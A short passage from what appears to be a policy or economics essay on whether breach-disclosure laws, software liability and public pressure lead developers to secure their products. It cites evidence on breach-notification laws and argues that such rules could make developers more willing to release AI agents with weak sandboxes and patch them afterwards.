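Evidence about legal duties is less direct. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared American states before and after they required companies to tell people about data breaches. The laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. Companies may have improved their security to avoid embarrassing announcements, but people who received a warning may also have protected themselves. Evidence about liability for faulty software is even scarcer, because licences have long protected most vendors from it.

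Replit began separating its databases within two days of Lemkin's complaint, a response that resembles the patching results. Public pressure can probably speed up a retrofit once a flaw is widely known. This is much weaker evidence of what developers do before release, when nobody outside the company may know that a control is missing. Developers can also keep selling a product while they patch it, but they lose sales if they delay its release until a sandbox is ready.

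Disclosure rules might even lead developers to release agents earlier. By pushing developers to invest in fast updates, the rules could make it more attractive to launch an agent with a weak sandbox and fix the sandbox later, as Arora and colleagues' earlier model implies.
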